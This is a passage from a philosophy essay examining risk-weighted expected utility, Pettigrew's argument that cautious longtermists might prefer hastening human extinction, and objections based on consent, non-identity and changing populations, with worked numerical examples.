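Another criticism is that the principle depends on thresholds. It requires no precautions against a harm just short of "serious" but a great deal against one slightly worse. In the table above, by contrast, the acceptable cost rises gradually with the chance of disaster. The strong principle also ignores the cost of precautions, so it would require the government to give up 500 even at a 2% chance of disaster, which Buchak's rule forbids on these numbers.

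Maximin, which compares options only by their worst cases, has a different problem. Six degrees of warming is the worst case under both policies and is equally bad under each, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even though one reduces the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%.

Buchak's rule needs probabilities, but the Precautionary Principle was meant for cases in which scientists can't supply them. Buchak leaves open how to combine the rule with vague or disputed odds. Still, many models may all give a risk of at least, say, 2%, and Buchak points out that this may be enough to justify a precaution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak discusses another basis for such policies, which is to decide as if the odds were unfavourable whenever we can't assign precise ones. That could justify precautions even for people who are neutral about known risks.

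### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Humanity's survival is a gamble, since the future might be wonderful or terrible. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses this uncertainty to challenge longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and improve the lives in it. The usual argument for longtermism is that such work has the highest expected value. Pettigrew keeps the longtermist's values but replaces expected utility with Buchak's theory.

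In Pettigrew's model, a donor can keep her money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He assumes a form of total utilitarianism on which the future's value is total human pleasure minus total human pain. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

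| Future | Value | Chance if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to either charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, giving to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion units. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of life.

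Pettigrew finds that a donor whose risk function is pᵏ, with k above 1.5, should give to the Quiet End Foundation instead, but on his numbers the switch happens at a k of about 1.41. A donor at that threshold gives the worse half of the outcomes only about 1.7 times the weight of the better half, so her caution is quite ordinary. The next table shows how much weight each extreme future gets.

| Attitude | Weight of the long happy future | Weight of the long miserable future |
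|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| k = 1.5 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 6.7 million |
| Default attitude | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 3.9 million |

Even the default attitude less than triples the weight of the long miserable future, but it almost eliminates the weight of the long happy one. The argument therefore depends much more on neglecting a small chance of a very good outcome than on giving extra weight to a very bad one. It also depends on how small the chance of the happy future is. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, the happy one would still be a hundred times as likely, but even a donor with the default attitude would give to the Happy Future Fund.

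### Whose caution?

So far, the conclusion applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader can turn back or climb on, and climbing on may take them all to the summit or injure them all badly. All eight agree about how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has no time to ask them, though she knows what each would prefer. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that a chooser should give extra weight to the more cautious people affected.

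Pettigrew's version of the Risk Principle is milder than Buchak's. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk, he doesn't think we must refuse it on their behalf. He thinks we should consider how likely the acquaintance is to have each attitude to risk, and give extra weight to the cautious ones. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone, so it wouldn't forbid choosing a holiday that could be either good or wonderful over one that is certain to be very good.

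For future people, he would combine the attitudes to risk in each possible population and then combine the results, again favouring caution. Studies suggest that most people are fairly cautious, and he expects this to continue. The combined attitude might then be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that most people who would turn back in the hikers case are relying on a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk. It wouldn't rule out giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the ticket can't hurt him.

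This objection is to the default itself. Buchak's rule, unlike Pettigrew's, isn't limited to harm, so it has trouble with the raffle ticket. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also mention more even-handed rules, such as using the average of the reasonable attitudes, or ranking one option above another only if every reasonable attitude agrees. The second rule wouldn't rank Buchak's two climate policies, because a risk-neutral future person prefers one and a very cautious future person prefers the other. But a duty not to cause harm without consent would still give a government a reason to limit emissions, and that reason wouldn't depend on how future people feel about risk.

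### Can better values block the conclusion?

Pettigrew tests whether the argument depends on his narrow view of what is good. Including animals or future artificial minds would add happiness to the best future and suffering to the worst, so it doesn't change the result. Art and science might add value to the happy future without making the miserable one worse. With k = 1.5, they would have to make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good to change the result, and with k = 1.6, about eight times as good. Under Buchak's default, they would have to make it hundreds of thousands of times as good.

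Some might instead hold that humanity's existence is valuable in itself, even in a miserable world. Pettigrew replies that people are valuable partly because of what they might do, such as creating things and caring for each other, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. He says much the same about our wish for humanity to survive and our debts to past generations. Most people want humanity to continue in a good way, and would not want it to continue however miserable life became.

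In the 2024 version of the article, Pettigrew expects many readers to find the result so unacceptable that they conclude one of the premises must be false, perhaps consequentialism or the theory of value joined to it. He remains agnostic. He presents the argument as a challenge to longtermists and doesn't want anyone to change where they donate.

This result is at least as much a problem for the cautious default as for total utilitarianism, because longtermists who maximize expected value also accept total utilitarianism but reach the opposite conclusion. A reader who finds it absurd to end humanity because of a one-in-ten-million danger, when a wonderful future is a hundred times as likely, could therefore keep total utilitarianism and reject the default.

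### Would caution favour extinction?

Even someone who accepts both premises need not choose extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a cautious donor could work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Making a miserable future mediocre or happy is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

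Pettigrew's own numbers strengthen this reply. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of a long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, because it prevents every kind of long future in the same tiny proportion. A third charity that shifted a one-in-a-trillion probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would do more good by the donor's own standard, and it would only have to reduce the chance of the miserable future by a thousandth of one per cent of its present value.

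Pettigrew anticipated part of this objection, noting that if the Happy Future Fund can spend some of its money on making the future better, so can the Quiet End Foundation. In his model, each charity multiplies the chance of the mediocre future relative to the miserable one by n, and the chance of the happy future by 2n. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead as n rises. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is almost 5, and with k = 2 it is still ahead when n is 9. But this comparison leaves out the third charity, which would spend everything on preventing misery and nothing on changing the chance of extinction.

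Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could cause a peaceful extinction. Many people want children, and voluntary extinction would require everyone to cooperate, with no accidents. Violent or destructive attempts could fail and leave the survivors in a worse world. In Pettigrew's model, the benefit to a cautious donor disappears if the attempt raises the chance of a long miserable future by more than about one in a trillion. These objections expose a weakness in Pettigrew's short list of options, but they don't refute the default or total utilitarianism.

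Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give another example that raises doubts about risk-weighted expected utility itself. It involves two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that every civilization becomes a dystopia, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia, worth 100 per planet. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious chooser prefers extinction. Humanity can end its own civilization now, or wait until it knows whether it can reach the other planet and end life there too. It has a 50% chance of being able to do so.

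| Choice | Possible results for the other planet | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End now | 30% dystopia, 70% utopia | −2 |
| Wait, then end every civilization within reach | 15% dystopia, 50% extinct, 35% utopia | −15.5 |

Waiting leads to an even chance of a result worth 0 or the same gamble as ending now, which is worth −2. Yet under the theory, waiting is worth −15.5, far less than either. The extra possibility in the middle reduces the weight on the best result much more than the weight on the worst. Someone who thought the gamble unacceptable should presumably welcome a chance to prevent it on another planet.

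Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson argued in 2024 that violations of this kind count against risk-weighted expected utility. They think anyone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a random choice between the two, which the theory doesn't guarantee. If they are right, the problem already arises when people choose for themselves, and a defender of the Risk Principle would need another way to represent caution.

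### People who might never exist

Pettigrew applies a single risk attitude to the population's total welfare, whereas Mogensen thinks respecting people's risk attitudes requires first working out what each option is worth to each person. But Mogensen's method fails when we are uncertain who will exist.

Suppose Csaba will be born only if the climate stays mild. To calculate what a policy is worth to him, we would need to know his welfare if the climate warms, but in that case he would not exist. Mogensen concludes that Csaba's risk-weighted welfare is undefined, and so is any total that includes it. A risk-neutral chooser can avoid the problem by adding up welfare within each outcome first, but a cautious chooser who did this would be going back to Pettigrew's method.

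One could count non-existence as a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this impossible to believe, since someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, not even zero. One could instead consider only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist, and treat everyone else as part of a more impersonal side of morality. He finds this reasonable, but it makes attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to choices about the distant future.

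A more natural repair is for the chooser to take each possible population in turn, work out what the option is worth to each member if that population exists, and add the results. She then applies the same caution to the gamble over which population will exist. Williamson gave Mogensen an example in which this method fails. It compares two gambles, G and H, over three equally likely states, and everyone has r(p) = p². The table shows each person's welfare.

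| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | not born | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | not born under G, 1 under H |

The only difference is that H gives Csaba a life worth living in State 3, where G leaves him unborn. Under G, each state has a different population, so once we know who exists, nothing is uncertain. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the value of G is

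4 + (2/3)² × 6 ≈ 6.67

Under H, the same three people exist in States 2 and 3. Given that they exist, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. The population is therefore worth 5.25, and the value of H is

4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 ≈ 4.56

Adding a life worth living has made the gamble worse under the rule, although it takes nothing from anyone. The added life puts States 2 and 3 into one group, so caution now applies within that group as well as between groups. A risk-neutral chooser would value G at 8 and H at 8.33.

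The example doesn't challenge the default for one existing person, but it counts against extending that default to changing populations. This problem affects climate policy as well as arguments about extinction. Buchak's figures treat future people as a fixed group, but energy and transport policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive under one policy would probably be almost entirely different from those alive under the other.

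This also weakens the argument from complaints. Suppose the industrious policy leads to a hot world, and a man born there has a hard life that is still worth living. He can't say that the precautionary policy would have been better for him, because under it he would never have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Mogensen concludes that our reasons to choose the better future in such cases must be impersonal.

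A government could respond by considering positions, such as whoever lives on a certain coast in 2150, instead of particular people. If the number of people is about the same under each policy, each position has a level of welfare in every outcome, and the calculations in Buchak's example still make sense. But the government could no longer claim to be justifying its choice to each individual. This response also doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would occupy the positions.

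### What has to be justified?

Pettigrew's own method avoids undefined values, since each outcome has a total however many people it contains. Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) defends the method against Mogensen's charge that it abandons the respect for people on which the Risk Principle rests. Utilitarianism sets our aim, but if many attitudes to risk are rational, it doesn't determine which one to use in pursuing that aim. Pettigrew thinks we can choose an attitude that we can justify to everyone affected, without treating respect as an extra part of the value of outcomes. On this view, we need to justify the attitude to them rather than the final choice.

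If they object that they all preferred the other option, he would answer that each of them was considering their own welfare, while the chooser was considering everyone's total welfare.

Mogensen replies that a consequentialist has no reason to fill the gap in this way. If several attitudes to risk are equally good ways of pursuing the best outcome, and nothing else matters morally, the chooser may use any of them. A duty to reflect other people's attitudes must come from a separate idea of respect, and people who hold that idea will probably also object when the chooser overrides a preference that everyone shares.

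Mogensen's argument is stronger, so the weak point is the combination of respect for attitudes to risk with pure total utilitarianism. Pettigrew's first argument still holds, because a cautious utilitarian can use her own attitude to risk. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't automatically remove the disturbing conclusion, because people in a miserable future could complain about having been born, while people who never exist can't complain about missing a happy life. Mogensen allows that respect for attitudes to risk might still incline some people towards voluntary extinction, but only people who reject consequentialism.

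### Policies that change attitudes to risk

A policy can also affect how cautious future people are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of a couple who can have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The earlier child has an equal chance of a very happy life and a very unhappy one, and will grow up cautious. The later child is certain to have a satisfactory life and will grow up bold.

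Suppose these lives are worth 10, −10 and 2. A cautious person with r(p) = p² values the gamble at −5 and prefers the certain 2. A bold person with r(p) = √p values the gamble at about 4.1 and prefers it to the certain 2. Whichever child the couple have, that child's attitude to risk favours having had the other, so the couple should have chosen differently.

They could avoid this by judging each option by the attitude of the child it would produce. In another example, a couple will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, wherever they live. The child would grow up cautious in the suburbs and bold in the city centre. Suppose the suburb is slightly more pleasant, which adds 1 to each outcome. Judged by the attitude of the child who would live there, the city is worth about 4.1 and the suburb −4. The couple would have to choose the city, although it offers the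 same odds of slightly worse lives.

Pettigrew partly anticipates the difficulty. He claims only that if we would reject a risk for each possible population, we should reject it when we don't know which of them will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be cautious enough, and add that the puzzles arise again if some populations are more cautious than others.

These examples count more against deference than against the cautious default. A couple who used the default for every possible child would value the first gamble at about −6.7 and have the later child, and in the second example they would choose the suburb. These answers are sensible because the couple apply the same attitude to risk whichever child is born. A government that knows nothing about the attitudes of people in 2150 can also apply one attitude to everyone. But if it could predict how its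 policies would shape those attitudes, the Risk Principle would require it to defer to them, and the same puzzles would arise.
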